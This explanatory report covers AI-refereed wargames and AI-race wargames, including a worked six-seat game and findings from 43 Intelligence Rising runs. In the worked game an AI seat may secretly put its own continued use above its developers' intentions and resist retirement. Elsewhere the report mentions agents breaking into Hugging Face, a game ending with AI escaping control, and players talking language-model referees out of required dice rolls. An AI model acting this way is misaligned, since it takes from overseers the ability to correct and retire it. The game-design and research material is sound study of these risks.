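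Wargaming Weekly's *What have I learnt from my first AI-adjudicated wargame?* describes AI rulings from a player's point of view. The writer played the United States in a zombie outbreak game on Providence, an online platform. Players wrote their moves in prose and received the results as team reports and news headlines. He offered the states $3 trillion if they accepted federal authority, and proposed a joint task force to the governments of South-East Asia. The next headlines reported that the stimulus "faces turbulence" but that the task force was going ahead. He then made nearly the same proposal to the African Union, which also agreed.

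So the referee didn't grant him everything. But the two agreements might have come from good offers or from a model that agrees too easily, and the player can't tell which from a headline. He finished second. He had earlier played the same scenario with human referees, including Max Brooks, who wrote the novel it is based on. His experience with both kinds of referee is useful, but two games with different opponents can't show which kind is better.

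Persuasive players may be able to talk a referee out of a required dice roll. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 22 language models as referees of a role-playing game in *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*. On average, the models skipped about 9 per cent of the dice rolls that the rules required, most often when a player gave plausible but irrelevant reasons.

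Epstein has made the most direct measurement of AI referees in a crisis game. He used 378 actions from nine games about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Seven roles, including the laboratory, the investigators and a regulator, followed a fixed script. Because he also kept the die rolls the same, any changed outcome had to come from the referee. He then ran the same referee twice on the same actions and counted how often it contradicted itself:

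| How the AI referee set the odds | Outcomes that changed on a second run |
|---|---|
| Started from a number in the rulebook and adjusted it | 3–6% |
| Chose the number freely | 14–16% |

With free judgement, that is more than 50 of the 378 actions. Replacing Anthropic's Opus 5 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro changed about three percentage points more outcomes than rerunning the same model, and nine games are too few to confirm even that difference. Organisers who use an AI referee should therefore probably put more effort into giving it a rulebook than into choosing the model.

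Epstein also tried a panel of four AI referees. It reversed 40 of the outcomes that the rulebook alone would have produced, but the total number of successes changed by only eight because most of the reversals cancelled out. An organiser who looked only at the success rate would have missed these reversals, though in a single game one of them may decide whether an investigation succeeds. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings, and every re-run changed how often that finding appeared. Mouat advises recording how far a panel's members disagree, but in this test the spread of their estimates did not show which rulings were fragile.

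The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Epstein belongs to the organisation whose game engine it tests. It measures consistency, not accuracy, so a referee that made the same mistake every time would score perfectly. It has no human referees for comparison, so it doesn't show whether 14 per cent is worse than what two experienced people would manage.

Organisers could find out fairly easily using the written orders from past games. They could give the same orders and die rolls to several human referees and several models, then count how often the rulings differ within each group and between the groups. Adding false or boastful claims to some of the orders would show whether such claims sway the human referees or the models more.

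## What does a complete game look like, from preparation to debrief?

A second example game, separate from the one about the stolen model, shows how the parts fit together in one afternoon. It has six seats, two people in Game Control and three 40-minute rounds, each representing a month. Its events are invented, so they are not evidence of how real laboratories behave.

### Start with the question

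The organisers want to know whether the US government would find out in time if an AI laboratory privately learned that its model might be unsafe. Before writing a scenario, they decide to record the round in which the government learns of the problem and who tells it. They define "in time" as before the laboratory finishes its next model at the end of round three.

This order follows the Naval Postgraduate School's *The Data Collection and Management Plan*, a guide for military wargamers. Designers work out what data would answer the question, then use that to determine what scenario and players they need.

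Each seat therefore has to affect the answer. Laboratory A has the problem. Laboratory B gains if A stops, which gives A a reason not to be honest about it. The US government can act on a warning, but the Chinese government and a Chinese laboratory give it a reason to want American laboratories to continue. The sixth seat is the AI system, which may be unsafe. A journalist would make a good seventh, but two people in Game Control will struggle to serve more than six seats.

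A game can still drift away from its question during play. Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings, held a game in Warsaw in September 2025 to test whether animal advocates' strategies would survive rapid progress in AI. It had 19 players and four rounds in three hours. The organisers wrote that next time they might require more of the players' actions to concern animals rather than the AI race. In the six-seat game, the secrets help keep play on the question, because each one either bears on Laboratory A's problem or distracts other players from it.

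| Seat | Public brief | Secret fact | Hidden pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Can inspect American laboratories and restrict chip exports | An uncertain report that China has stolen the weights of Laboratory A's model | A senator will publish the report after round two unless the president shows that someone is investigating |
| Chinese government | Funds Chinese laboratories and can restrict exports | A source at a power company can estimate how much electricity Laboratory A uses | The leadership wants a decision on joining any American pause by the end of round three |
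| Laboratory A | Has the best model and is training its successor | The current model failed a safety test, and no other player knows | Its main investor will leave if the successor is not ready by the end of round three |
| Laboratory B | A few months behind A | Has a finished model that has passed only half of its safety checks | The board will replace its head if it falls further behind A |
| Chinese laboratory | About a year behind A and short of chips | Has found a cheaper way to train models and is about to catch up | Its best researchers will leave unless it soon lets them publish the method |
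| AI system | Laboratory A's current model, which also helps A's researchers | Its goal, which a die roll decides | Laboratory A will retire it when the successor is ready |

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

Game Control also has a page of facts that no player knows. The theft report is wrong, because American analysts mistook the Chinese laboratory's fast progress for a sign of stolen technology. The die roll for the AI's goal also determines what the failed test meant. On a 1 to 3, the AI does what its developers intend and the test was faulty. On a 4 to 6, the AI puts its own continued use first and the failure was a real warning. In this run the roll is a 5. Only Game Control and the AI's player see it, so Laboratory A's head can't be sure she has anything to confess.

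Secret goals in the players' briefs influence the result, so if Laboratory A's head hides the test, the investor's threat is part of the reason. The organisers can still observe how far the news spreads when somebody has a reason to hide it, and what persuades the laboratory head to reveal it.

### Before the day

NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* calls for at least one complete trial of every game, and ideally a second to check that the fixes worked. Sentient Futures first ran the AI Futures Project's exercise as written to learn how it worked. It then ran a version with a new scenario about animals, and made further changes before Warsaw. For the six-seat game, the most useful thing to test with colleagues before officials play is whether two people can write six private reports in the eleven minutes the timetable allows.

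The Naval Postgraduate School recommends giving players the scenario and their roles at least a week ahead, while the NATO handbook warns organisers to assume that players will not read a dense packet. Keeping the public brief and each private brief to one page would satisfy both. The public brief goes out two weeks before the game and the private briefs one week before. Reading them may not be enough, though. One player in Warsaw thought the animal organisations had been badly underprepared and doubted that anyone had worked out a strategy. Each private brief can therefore end by asking the player to write down what she wants by the end of round three and whose help she needs.

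Players should agree to the terms in writing before they receive a private brief. They need to know that other players may lie to them, that Game Control will withhold facts, and that they can leave at any time without giving a reason. They also need to know what the organisers will record, who will read it and whether anyone will publish it. If a manager has volunteered a member of staff, the organisers should ask that person in private, because it is hard to refuse in front of a manager.

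According to the NATO handbook, some players refuse to make any decisions in a wargame because they fear being judged for a wrong one. Promising not to report players' play to their employers should help. OpAnalytics notes that players may suspect observers of being there to evaluate them, so Game Control should introduce the note-taker and pass round a blank copy of the note-taking form.

Players in a small game can be identified even when their names are left out. If the organisers publish the list of players and quote "the head of Laboratory B", anyone can work out who said it. They have to choose between publishing the list and attributing remarks to seats. Sentient Futures published players' reflections as paraphrases without names, which is safer with 19 players than with six.

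Confidentiality also has to cover real secrets. A player who works at an AI laboratory may know of a real failed test and be tempted to say in the debrief that the same thing happened at her company. Game Control should ask players beforehand to use only public knowledge about their employers. If someone reveals confidential information anyway, Game Control should stop the discussion and leave the remark out of the record.

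### Marking everything as fictional

Players will handle realistic reports of theft and dangerous AI, which can cause a false alarm if they reach people who expect real reports. This happened in 1979 at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. According to the U.S. Space Force, a test of new warning software at NORAD's computer site inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, that November called for simulating a third world war on an off-line backup system.

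On 9 November the simulated attack appeared on the live warning display. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded an explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. The display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, and NORAD's duty staff could not immediately tell that they were simulated. Within a minute, officers at other headquarters noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally but had detected no launches. An emergency conference dismissed the attack less than six minutes after the first alarm.

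The alarm still launched ten fighters and the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, though without the president on board, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, but the Archive calls that account a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that nobody could reproduce the failure after four months of investigation, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

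Brown found the episode reassuring on the whole, because people had caught the error and no American nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. But Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1985 GAO, Congress's auditor, testified that the false warnings of those years had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

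Since nobody knew exactly what had gone wrong, NORAD kept tests away from the live system. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes a separate test site that cost $16 million. It also describes how NORAD changed its line checks after two more false alarms in June 1980. NORAD had been checking its lines by sending missile warnings with the number of missiles set to zero, and a faulty component filled in other numbers. It replaced these with an ordinary test message that did not look like a warning.

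An AI wargame isn't connected to missile forces, but its papers spread more easily. A player could photograph a page headed "US intelligence: model weights stolen", and a journalist or investor could see it a minute later and would have no satellite data to check it against. Both of NORAD's remedies suit this problem. Players should use accounts set up for the game and never their work email. Game Control should also make its papers look different from real documents by leaving out agency letterheads and inventing names for the laboratories.

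It is safer to mark fiction in the sentence itself, as in "In the exercise, Laboratory A has announced a pause," than to rely only on a label at the top of the page. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a hypothetical case in which one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing and a third uses the briefing as background. If the label is lost along the way, an officer sees three reports that agree but all come from one invented event. According to the article, there is no known case of this happening, but a player's laptop may run software that summarises meetings automatically, which could start such a chain.

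Players may also mistake a real event for part of the game, so they need an agreed phrase, such as "this is real", for a fire alarm or an urgent call from home.

### Round two in full

Each round gives players 4 minutes to read, 16 to negotiate, 5 to write one private order and 4 to announce one public action. Game Control then has 11 minutes to make rulings and write reports. Contrary Research's game allows only two minutes each for open discussion, private talks and orders. That keeps five teams moving, but at that pace Laboratory A's head would have little time to decide whom to trust.

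While they wait for the rulings, players write down three estimates for each of the three laboratories: the chance that it is hiding a safety problem, the chance that someone has stolen its model, and the chance that it will keep its public promises. Game Control asks the same questions about all three laboratories because asking only about Laboratory A would reveal its secret.

In round one, the Chinese laboratory released a much better model than anyone had expected. The president took this as a sign that the theft report was true. Laboratory A's head told nobody about the failed test.

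When negotiation opens in round two, the president asks both American laboratories to pause training for a month while his officials "review security". He does not mention the theft report. Laboratory B's head agrees to pause if A does. Laboratory A's head would lose the investor if she paused, but refusing might bring inspectors who would find the failed test. She asks the AI system for advice, and it recommends the pause.

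Nobody could infer the AI's goal from that advice. An AI that did what its developers intended might well recommend caution, and so would one that wanted to stay in use, because a pause postpones its retirement. To address this game's question, the AI's player only has to choose what to recommend and what to reveal, which takes no technical knowledge of how an AI might escape control.

Laboratory A's head then gives a private order to carry on training and publicly promises to stop. Game Control doesn't react. One of its two members, the referee, makes the rulings, and the other, the record-keeper, writes everything down:

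| Entry | What the record-keeper writes |
|---|---|
| Laboratory A's private order | "Continue training the successor at our second data centre. Thirty staff, nobody else to know." |
| Laboratory A's public promise | "We are pausing all training of our next model for one month, starting today." |
| Chinese government's private order | "Ask our source at the power company whether Laboratory A is using less electricity." |
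| Ruling on the training | It continues without a die roll, because A owns the site and has the staff |
| Ruling on the source | 40 per cent chance of a clear answer, because the source sees only totals for the district |
| Roll | 15 on a 20-sided die, where 13 or more succeeds |
| New true state | The successor is on schedule, and Beijing knows that A's electricity use has not fallen |

The source for Beijing's report has seen electricity figures, but Laboratory A also uses electricity to run its current model for customers. If Game Control wrote in the report that A was still training, it would be giving the Chinese player a conclusion he should have to reach himself.

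| Who receives it | Report at the end of round two |
|---|---|
| US government | The agencies have found no second source for the theft report and now think it less likely. The senator agrees to wait. |
| Chinese government | Laboratory A's electricity use has not fallen since its announcement. |
| Laboratory A | Training is on schedule. Your staff have heard no questions about the second data centre. |
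| Laboratory B | Your training has stopped, and the safety checks on your finished model are going well. The board asks when you will catch up with A. |
| Chinese laboratory | Your researchers will wait one more month for permission to publish. |
| AI system | Laboratory A's staff are still sending you work on the successor. |
| Everyone | Both American laboratories have announced a pause. Beijing has not said whether it will join. |

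The president asked for the pause and has no reason to doubt it. Beijing has a clue that A is breaking its promise, and the AI system has something close to proof. Either could tell Washington in round three, try to get something in return, or say nothing.

In this run, the Chinese government publishes the electricity figures. The president first suspects propaganda, then threatens Laboratory A with an inspection. In round three, the laboratory's head asks to meet him privately and admits to both the secret training and the failed test. He orders her to stop, and she does, just in time.

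### An hour for the debrief

Play lasts two hours and the debrief lasts one. The organisers should keep the full hour for the debrief even if the game starts late. Players begin the debrief by taking off their seat badges and going back to their own names, because the person who played Laboratory A's head has spent the game deceiving people, and the others should not treat that as her own conduct.

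Avin and colleagues reveal the hidden facts as soon as play ends. A delay of five minutes is worthwhile, because once players hear about the failed test, many will remember having suspected it. During the delay, each player writes down final estimates and the reason for her most important decision. The secrets can then come out in this order:

1. Laboratory B's head, who knew least about A, explains why he believed in the pause.
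2. The president reads out the theft report, the Chinese laboratory's head explains the cheaper training method, and Game Control confirms that there was no theft.
3. The players reveal their hidden pressures, and the Chinese government reveals its source at the power company.
4. Laboratory A's head tells everyone about the failed test, which only the president has heard about so far.
5. The AI's player reveals its goal, and Game Control explains what that meant for the test.

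The failed test comes late because it is the subject of the game and players will want to talk about little else afterwards. Nobody can judge whether A's head was right to worry until they know the AI's goal, so that comes last.

Game Control then reads out its record of round two, with the promise next to the order. For each turning point, the group works out what the players chose and what Game Control or the briefs contributed:

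| Turning point | What players chose | What Game Control or the briefs contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A promised a pause and kept training | Its head chose to do both | The brief included the investor's threat |
| Beijing learned about the electricity | The Chinese government chose to look | The referee set the odds at 40 per cent, and the die came up 15 |
| Beijing published the figures | The Chinese government chose publicity over a private deal | The brief set a deadline for a decision on the pause |
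| Laboratory A's head confessed | She chose to, after the president's threat | The referee had told her that inspectors could arrive that week |

The second row matters most for the game's question. At those odds, the source would have given no clear answer in six runs out of ten, and the president might never have threatened an inspection. Game Control should ask the Chinese player what he would have done without the figures, and A's head whether she would have confessed anyway. Their answers are weaker evidence than decisions made during play, but they show how much of the ending depended on one die roll.

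Players will dispute some rulings. Laboratory B's head might say that thirty engineers could never keep such a secret. The referee reads out the recorded reason for the ruling, writes down the objection and moves on, because arguing the point again would use up the hour. Avin and colleagues consider these objections crucial for correcting a facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge. If several groups raise the same objection, the organisers should probably change the rule and note which runs used the new version.

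Finally, each player says whether she achieved her goals and why. The head of Laboratory A lost her investor, but she may count the confession as a success if she came to believe that the model was dangerous.

### Records that another run can use

The NATO handbook suggests at least one or two analysts for each team in an analytic wargame. With only two people in Game Control, the six-seat game has to rely on what players write down themselves. The organisers should keep:

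- the exact version of every brief, and the die roll for the AI's goal
- each player's line of work and whether she has played before, without her name
- every order, ruling and report, including the odds and the die rolls
- the players' estimates after each round
- the round in which the US government learned of the failed test, and who told it
- anything that departed from the plan, such as a late start or a corrected mistake.

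The estimates can show differences between runs that end the same way. For example, the government might learn of the test in round three of two runs. In one, the president might already have been close to the truth, having raised his estimate of the chance that Laboratory A was hiding a problem from 15 to 60 per cent. In the other, his estimate might have stayed at 15 per cent until the confession, so he depended entirely on somebody telling him.

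The Naval Postgraduate School warns that players may never finish a survey at home, so Game Control should collect all the forms before anyone leaves. The school also recommends bringing players back together to check a short first report. They can correct anything the note-takers misunderstood and add any missing results.

To find out whether the investor's threat matters, the organisers could play the game ten times, five with the threat and five without it, and change nothing else. Suppose the government learns in time in one of the five runs with the threat and in four of the five without it. Even if the threat made no difference, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five, because 52 of the 252 ways to pick which five of the ten runs end well give such a split. Organisers who can manage only a few runs should therefore compare the players' reasons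 and estimates as well as the endings.

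## What did 43 games of Intelligence Rising show about AI races?

In Intelligence Rising, companies almost always raced when research was public, governments rarely agreed to slow down, and no team held back its most advanced AI at the last moment because it might be unsafe. The organisers ran the game 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024, for almost 200 hours of play, while few organisers of AI wargames run the same game even ten times. Gruetzemacher and colleagues published the findings in the journal *Futures* in 2025.

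### Where the findings come from

Three of the four authors ran the games. Shahar Avin ran 20, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, including some they ran together. The fourth, Alexander Saeri, ran none and organised the comparison of the others' experiences.

Five games were played at effective altruism conferences, with 20 to 60 players each. People in that movement generally take a strong interest in AI risk. The other 38 were arranged by existing groups, including university classes, think tanks, student groups, insurers and AI companies, and usually had 8 to 12 players. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Many players already knew the arguments about dangerous AI, so ignorance can't easily explain what they did.

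After each game, the facilitators were meant to fill in a form recounting its early, middle, late and final stages and ranking eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats, by prominence. They did this for 17 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator had also written a report for the client.

Saeri gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms. The three then separately wrote down what decision-makers should know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and strategies recurred, and how their own views had changed. They then put their notes on a shared online board, grouped similar ones and named the groups. The notes on recurring storylines and strategies formed twelve groups.

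The findings are therefore what three experienced referees remember, with partial records to help them. They mostly describe frequencies in words, not numbers:

| What happened | How often the facilitators saw it |
|---|---|
| Companies raced when all research was public | Almost always |
| States raced through companies that they backed | In most games |
| States raced each other directly | In a large minority of games |
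| The side that was behind attacked to stop the leader | In quite a few games |
| Somebody used nuclear weapons | In a few games |
| More than one team reached RTAI on the final turn | Often |
| Teams agreed to slow RTAI or develop it jointly | In few games |
| At least one party secretly broke such an agreement | Usually |
| At least one team championed AI safety | In almost every game |

### Why companies raced

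When a company published a breakthrough, its rivals could all start on the next step, so the advantage went to whoever had the most research capacity. Companies used their actions to recruit researchers or poach them from one another, and chose projects that would let them do more research later. In examples from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Alphabet opens research centres in Europe and Africa, while Tencent funds university scholarships and recruits through its video games.

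Governments usually joined the race by paying for a company's research, buying its services or forming a partnership with it. Governments that raced directly often nationalised a company first, because the companies were better at research. If neither government intervened, American companies were more likely to reach RTAI first. But safety often went unaddressed in those games, and China sometimes responded with force.

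### Safety in speeches and in budgets

Companies spent a fair amount of their negotiating time telling both governments, including the rival one, how important AI safety was. They also did some safety research, occasionally in joint projects. But as RTAI came closer, the companies trying to build it put most of their capacity into unlocking the next technology. They either ignored safety until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it. A typical company rushed to assign researchers to the safety technologies it lacked when it was already preparing to deploy.

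Some companies also lied. In one example, Microsoft signed a treaty promising not to advance AI capabilities until all the safety research was complete, then continued in secret.

Part of the explanation is that published safety research helps every team, but only the team that does it has to spend resources on it. The facilitators came to think laboratories and states would probably never contribute equally. They still favour agreements to share safety research, even if some parties use the results and contribute nothing.

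TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a later game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. In the game, research breakthroughs had put human-level AI within reach by 2027, but no team spent anything on safety research that turn. Gruetzemacher, the moderator, warned the players that a catastrophe was only a matter of time. They kept racing, and one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The game ended with the model improving itself, escaping human control and killing everyone.

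### No team waited at the last moment

The Paris ending is consistent with the other games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that they never saw a team delay deploying RTAI because of imminent safety concerns, although in almost all of the 43 games the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team that choice.

This result covers only teams that already had RTAI and could have held it back. The facilitators report that some players paused AI development before reaching RTAI, and that this often prevented a catastrophe. The result also excludes a few games that ended before RTAI, when one side gained a decisive lead in cyber power.

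Many of these players came from backgrounds where AI safety is a common concern, and some had argued for it earlier in the same game. They probably went ahead because they expected someone else to. A team that thinks its rival will deploy this turn may believe that waiting would give the rival control of the future without making anyone safer. Teams also have little reason to save anything for later on the final turn.

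### Teams formed national blocs

The facilitators presented the Chinese government and the Chinese technology company as separate teams, but the two groups spent most of their turns around one table, planning their actions together without being told to. The US government's players, by contrast, had to spend early turns persuading American companies to join a common strategy.

American companies usually sided with the US government but often wanted something in return, such as lighter regulation. They also hid their actions from their government much more often than Chinese companies did. Autonomous weapons were a common source of tension. In quite a few games, a US company agreed to develop them in exchange for government resources, sometimes in secret. In others, the company refused.

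Players often formed joint organisations in the middle of a game, such as an industry body for AI safety. Later, China tended to nationalise its company, while the United States tended to form a public-private partnership. In many of these partnerships, the company kept the final decision on deploying RTAI and the government provided military protection.

The rules partly explain this difference. The facilitators made American attempts at nationalisation pass extra checks, which represented opposition in Congress or a legal challenge by the company, so nationalising was harder for US players. But no rule made the two Chinese teams sit together, so their choice to do so is better evidence of how players saw the relationship between a Chinese company and the state.

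### The side that was behind attacked

Once one bloc was about to deploy RTAI, the other had a reason to stop it by force. In the facilitators' example, China and Tencent discover through spying or published research that Alphabet is close, and they launch a joint cyber operation to halt the project, or at least to get into a position to steal the technology. American teams did the same when they were behind.

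Players usually reasoned defensively. Without a treaty protecting other states after RTAI, the losing side could expect to live permanently under the winner's values, so even a very risky attack could seem justified. Good safety work by the leader did not remove that fear, and facilitators often saw successful safety efforts come to nothing because the side that was behind started a war.

War never improved the outcome of a game. It destroyed data centres, killed researchers, led to the loss of safety research and gave everyone a reason to deploy AI quickly before the next attack. The facilitators became significantly more worried about a real military conflict over AI as they ran more sessions.

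Cyber power did more damage than armies in many games. Teams used it early on to spy and to sabotage research, and late in the game it could decide the outcome. By then, one bloc often led in cyber power while the other led in AI research. The bloc with more cyber power could steal the other's research on the final turn and overturn a race that had seemed settled. Many players realized only then that they had failed to protect years of progress.

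Building up military forces seemed less destabilising than building up cyber power. The facilitators suggest this could be because rivals can see an army grow, while a team can acquire cyber power in secret. Players also seemed to feel that a cyberattack broke fewer norms than a military attack, which made it easier to order.

Taiwan came up often because of its chip factories, but it seldom decided a game. In about a third of the most recent games, computing power was the main reason for China's actions towards the island, and Chinese forces seized the factories. This slowed Western companies considerably, and sometimes helped China if it could restart production. Losing the chips tended to delay AI progress without stopping it, and also made the world less stable.

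### Several winners at once

In these games, several teams often reached RTAI on the same final turn, either because a basic breakthrough had become public or because one team had stolen another's work. The facilitator could also release a breakthrough as an independent discovery, so some of these ties came from Game Control.

The world was no safer when teams finished together, because each team rolled separately for safety and one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending.

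### Governments regulated the last problem

While companies were automating jobs on a large scale or pursuing RTAI, some government players were still working on misinformation, data governance and autonomous weapons. They usually made policy in response to problems that AI products had already caused. Global stability typically fell from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. According to CSER, each turn represents two years, so the fall took less than a decade of game time.

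The designers intended some of this. They built the game so that companies would move ahead and create problems unless governments regulated or planned early. The limit on policy actions also left governments little room to address problems that had not happened yet. Government players could still act early, but in most games they didn't do it enough.

Governments sometimes took strong action on AI safety in the first turns and then moved on to other goals. AI affected US politics from the start, but it became the decisive issue in a presidential election in only a few games, near the end. Players' own worries changed faster. They tended to discuss privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms in the first couple of turns, especially before the release of ChatGPT, and usually turned to catastrophic risks later.

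The facilitators also underestimated how fast AI would progress. They made progress in the game faster than they expected in reality, so that players would consider the possibility. By 2024, the game's pace had proved more accurate than their expectations.

### How one treaty formed and failed

Teams rarely agreed to slow RTAI or develop it together. Many started talks too late, under time pressure at the end of the game, and usually found no terms that satisfied both governments. When they signed a hurried agreement, a team often defected, and the game ended in cyberattacks or war. The defector was typically a team with a lot of research capacity, which had the most to gain by continuing.

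In the online game where Alphabet's player openly did forbidden research, the players started early enough but still failed. This game was probably one of the 43. Gruetzemacher refereed, two people played the United States, and one each played China, Tencent and Alphabet. The players later published their own accounts.

The introductory slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, list two ways to win. A team can safely develop a transformative technology or keep one of its scores, such as cyber power, three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if stability reaches zero or if anyone develops a transformative technology without enough safety measures. The slides don't list a victory shared by all the teams.

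China's player had played before, and secretly began building cyber power in the first round. In public, he asked the Americans to share technology in return for China's responsible behaviour. The US team initially proposed that everyone publish their safety research. Over six years of game time, this proposal grew into the Singapore Agreement, named after the voice channel where the players negotiated. The US would police Alphabet's research into more capable AI, China would police Tencent's, and safety research would be public. The agreement helped calm a naval clash near Taiwan, because the agreement could not go ahead without peace.

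However, it had serious gaps. The early version had no arbiter and gave governments no assurance of oversight. It also did not bind companies outside the game's four teams, such as OpenAI and Sony, some of which continued to advance. The first draft required China to sign a ban on hacking and give up a point of cyber power, but China's player left that line out when he posted the second draft. A US player, under pressure to finish that round, signed without noticing.

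China then came close to winning the game through cyber power. To prevent this, the Americans privately agreed to let Alphabet break the treaty and research cyber weapons. Alphabet's player went much further. He feared that an outside company would build transformative AI first, and he thought that if anyone was going to build it, it should be Alphabet, which had the most AI researchers and had done the most safety work.

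His mistake was to do it openly. By the time a US player realised what was happening, the team had used both of its actions for the turn and had about two minutes left to respond. China attacked Alphabet's servers and its headquarters. The Americans offered to submit to Chinese rule if that would stop the race, but their dice roll failed, so they backed Alphabet's attempt to finish. The attack had left Alphabet with one unit of research talent, and its roll failed too. In Gruetzemacher's account, a newly elected US president responded to the attack with nuclear weapons, and China won anyway through its cyber power.

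Every party contributed to this failure. China was arming while it negotiated, Washington agreed to one violation, and Alphabet used that permission for a worse one. But the scoring also discouraged cooperation. The Americans first defected to stop China from winning by three points, and real governments have no such victory condition. One of the US players wrote afterwards that a rival's victory would have been better than everyone losing, and wanted a version of the game with a cooperative way to win. Replaying the scenario with that change would show how much of the collapse came from the rules.

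The ending also complicates the finding that no team waited. After its victory, China chose to spend years checking safety procedures before full deployment, and its system turned out to be safe. If the game was one of the 43, the facilitators may have treated this pause as part of the closing story and not as a delay over imminent concerns. By then China had no rival left to overtake it. One game can't prove much, but this one fits the idea that teams refuse to wait mainly because they fear being second.

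### What came before good endings

Good endings almost always involved cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that these endings were most likely when players recognised the size of the problem early, built trust over several years of game time, and then signed agreements with rigorous verification. Sharing research, coordinating safety work and pausing before RTAI all helped.

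At least one team championed safety in almost every game, though the facilitators suspect that some did so cynically to gain soft power. A safety champion often steered the game towards more careful deployment, but other teams could still race or attack.

The facilitators also came to think that the best outcomes often require guarantees of autonomy, in which the side that reaches RTAI first promises to let the other side keep its government and values. This removes the main reason for the last-minute attack. But each side must also accept that a political system it opposes may last indefinitely, which players on both sides found hard to promise.

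Such a promise is also hard to enforce. Suppose China agrees to let Western states build their own RTAI if it builds RTAI first. Once China has RTAI, the West may have no way to make it keep that promise. The facilitators conclude that the protection would have to be built into the AI systems beforehand and confirmed by inspectors. Governments would then have to open some of their most secret projects to a rival.

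According to the facilitators, nationalising companies was the most effective way to solve the coordination problem, especially alongside international agreements. They recommend that governments prepare options for nationalisation early, with safeguards, rather than improvise them in a crisis. Only a few games followed this path, and secret defections could ruin those too. The extra checks on American nationalisation also make it hard to compare how well the policy worked in the two countries.

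Even when players had a verified agreement that nobody tried to break, the facilitator typically still rolled a die for the ending, to represent how hard it is to govern RTAI and make it safe. Nobody assigned some groups to build trust and others not to, so players who were inclined to cooperate may have produced both the trust and the good ending.

### Elections and China depend on who is playing

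Every second turn, a die roll decided a US presidential election, adjusted for factors such as unemployment or foreign interference. American players often spent the turn before an election trying to win it. The facilitators report that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president was usually very disruptive, because other states could no longer rely on existing agreements. They also report that such games tended to end badly.

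They add that the size of the effect typically depended on how players portrayed the new president. A player who suddenly has to represent the other party needs to show that something has changed, and abandoning the last president's agreement is an obvious way to do it. The games therefore give better grounds for worrying about treaties that depend on one administration than for predicting what either party would do. In 2025, Gruetzemacher told Axios that race conditions were "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States" and that prospects for responsible development were not looking good.

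The findings about China are just as open to dispute. Players on the Chinese government team tended to fund safety research and to act more predictably than the American team, and the facilitators considered them at least as diligent about safety. In games that China won, teams had often reduced the safety risks as far as they could.

Over the years, the facilitators grew more accepting of a Chinese victory, especially under an agreement that protected Western autonomy. They describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, and argue that losing a race while keeping those values is far better than a global catastrophe. That argument doesn't depend on the games, but the claim that China would be the more responsible power does, because it comes from how mostly American and European players imagined Chinese leaders. Of the 35 games for which the study lists the client's country,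 one was for a group in Singapore and none was for a group in China.

China was played very differently in the Singapore Agreement game. Its player had asked for the role because he expected the other players to be kind people who cared about safe AI, and he planned to exploit that. Afterwards he thought he had been too calculating about China's reputation abroad, and guessed that real Chinese politicians care more about keeping their positions at home.

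## Do other AI wargames find the same thing?

Other AI wargames partly support the findings from Intelligence Rising. Players in several of them also favoured racing when they feared a rival would reach the most advanced AI first, and in one game an early pause prevented a disaster. But the largest series of games seats only one side, and players have published accounts of only a few runs of the other games.

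### Two RAND games about rival states

RAND built a game called Tsunami to explore how AGI would affect relations between states. According to RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025), the game is about the decisions national leaders make as they develop AGI and bring it into their societies while coping with economic, military and cultural problems. RAND drew lessons from the game about how nations might behave during that period and how to design games for similar policy questions.

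Intelligence Rising mostly leaves out the second half of that subject, because play usually ends soon after a team deploys RTAI. A government that has AGI still has to decide which ministries, companies and armed forces will use it, and its rivals may catch up or attack in the meantime. If this takes years, coming second may be less disastrous than the players of Intelligence Rising feared, but a game that ends so soon after deployment can't test that.

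A newer RAND game, Breakwater, studies attacks like those that teams in Intelligence Rising launched when they were behind. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) examines when the United States or China would use cyberattacks, military force or other hostile means to slow the other's progress, and how each side's beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks it will take. For example, a team that thought its rival was five years away would have more time to negotiate and less reason to strike. RAND published its first results in April 2026, after early plays of the game, and called them initial observations and hypotheses.

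### Infinite Potential: one government in a crisis

In RAND's Infinite Potential series, by contrast, 10 to 16 people spend two hours responding to a crisis RAND wrote in advance. They need no preparation, and in many of the games they play the US Principals Committee. An expert briefs them and answers questions. In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the players advise the president again. Note-takers record what the players argued about, which capabilities they lacked and which plans they wished somebody had already written.

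Rich Girven of RAND says it had held 52 of these sessions by autumn 2025, using nine scenarios and totaling more than 1,400 player hours. That is about 13 players per session. Girven says the aim is "not prediction but preparedness", so RAND did not design the series to measure how often countries race.

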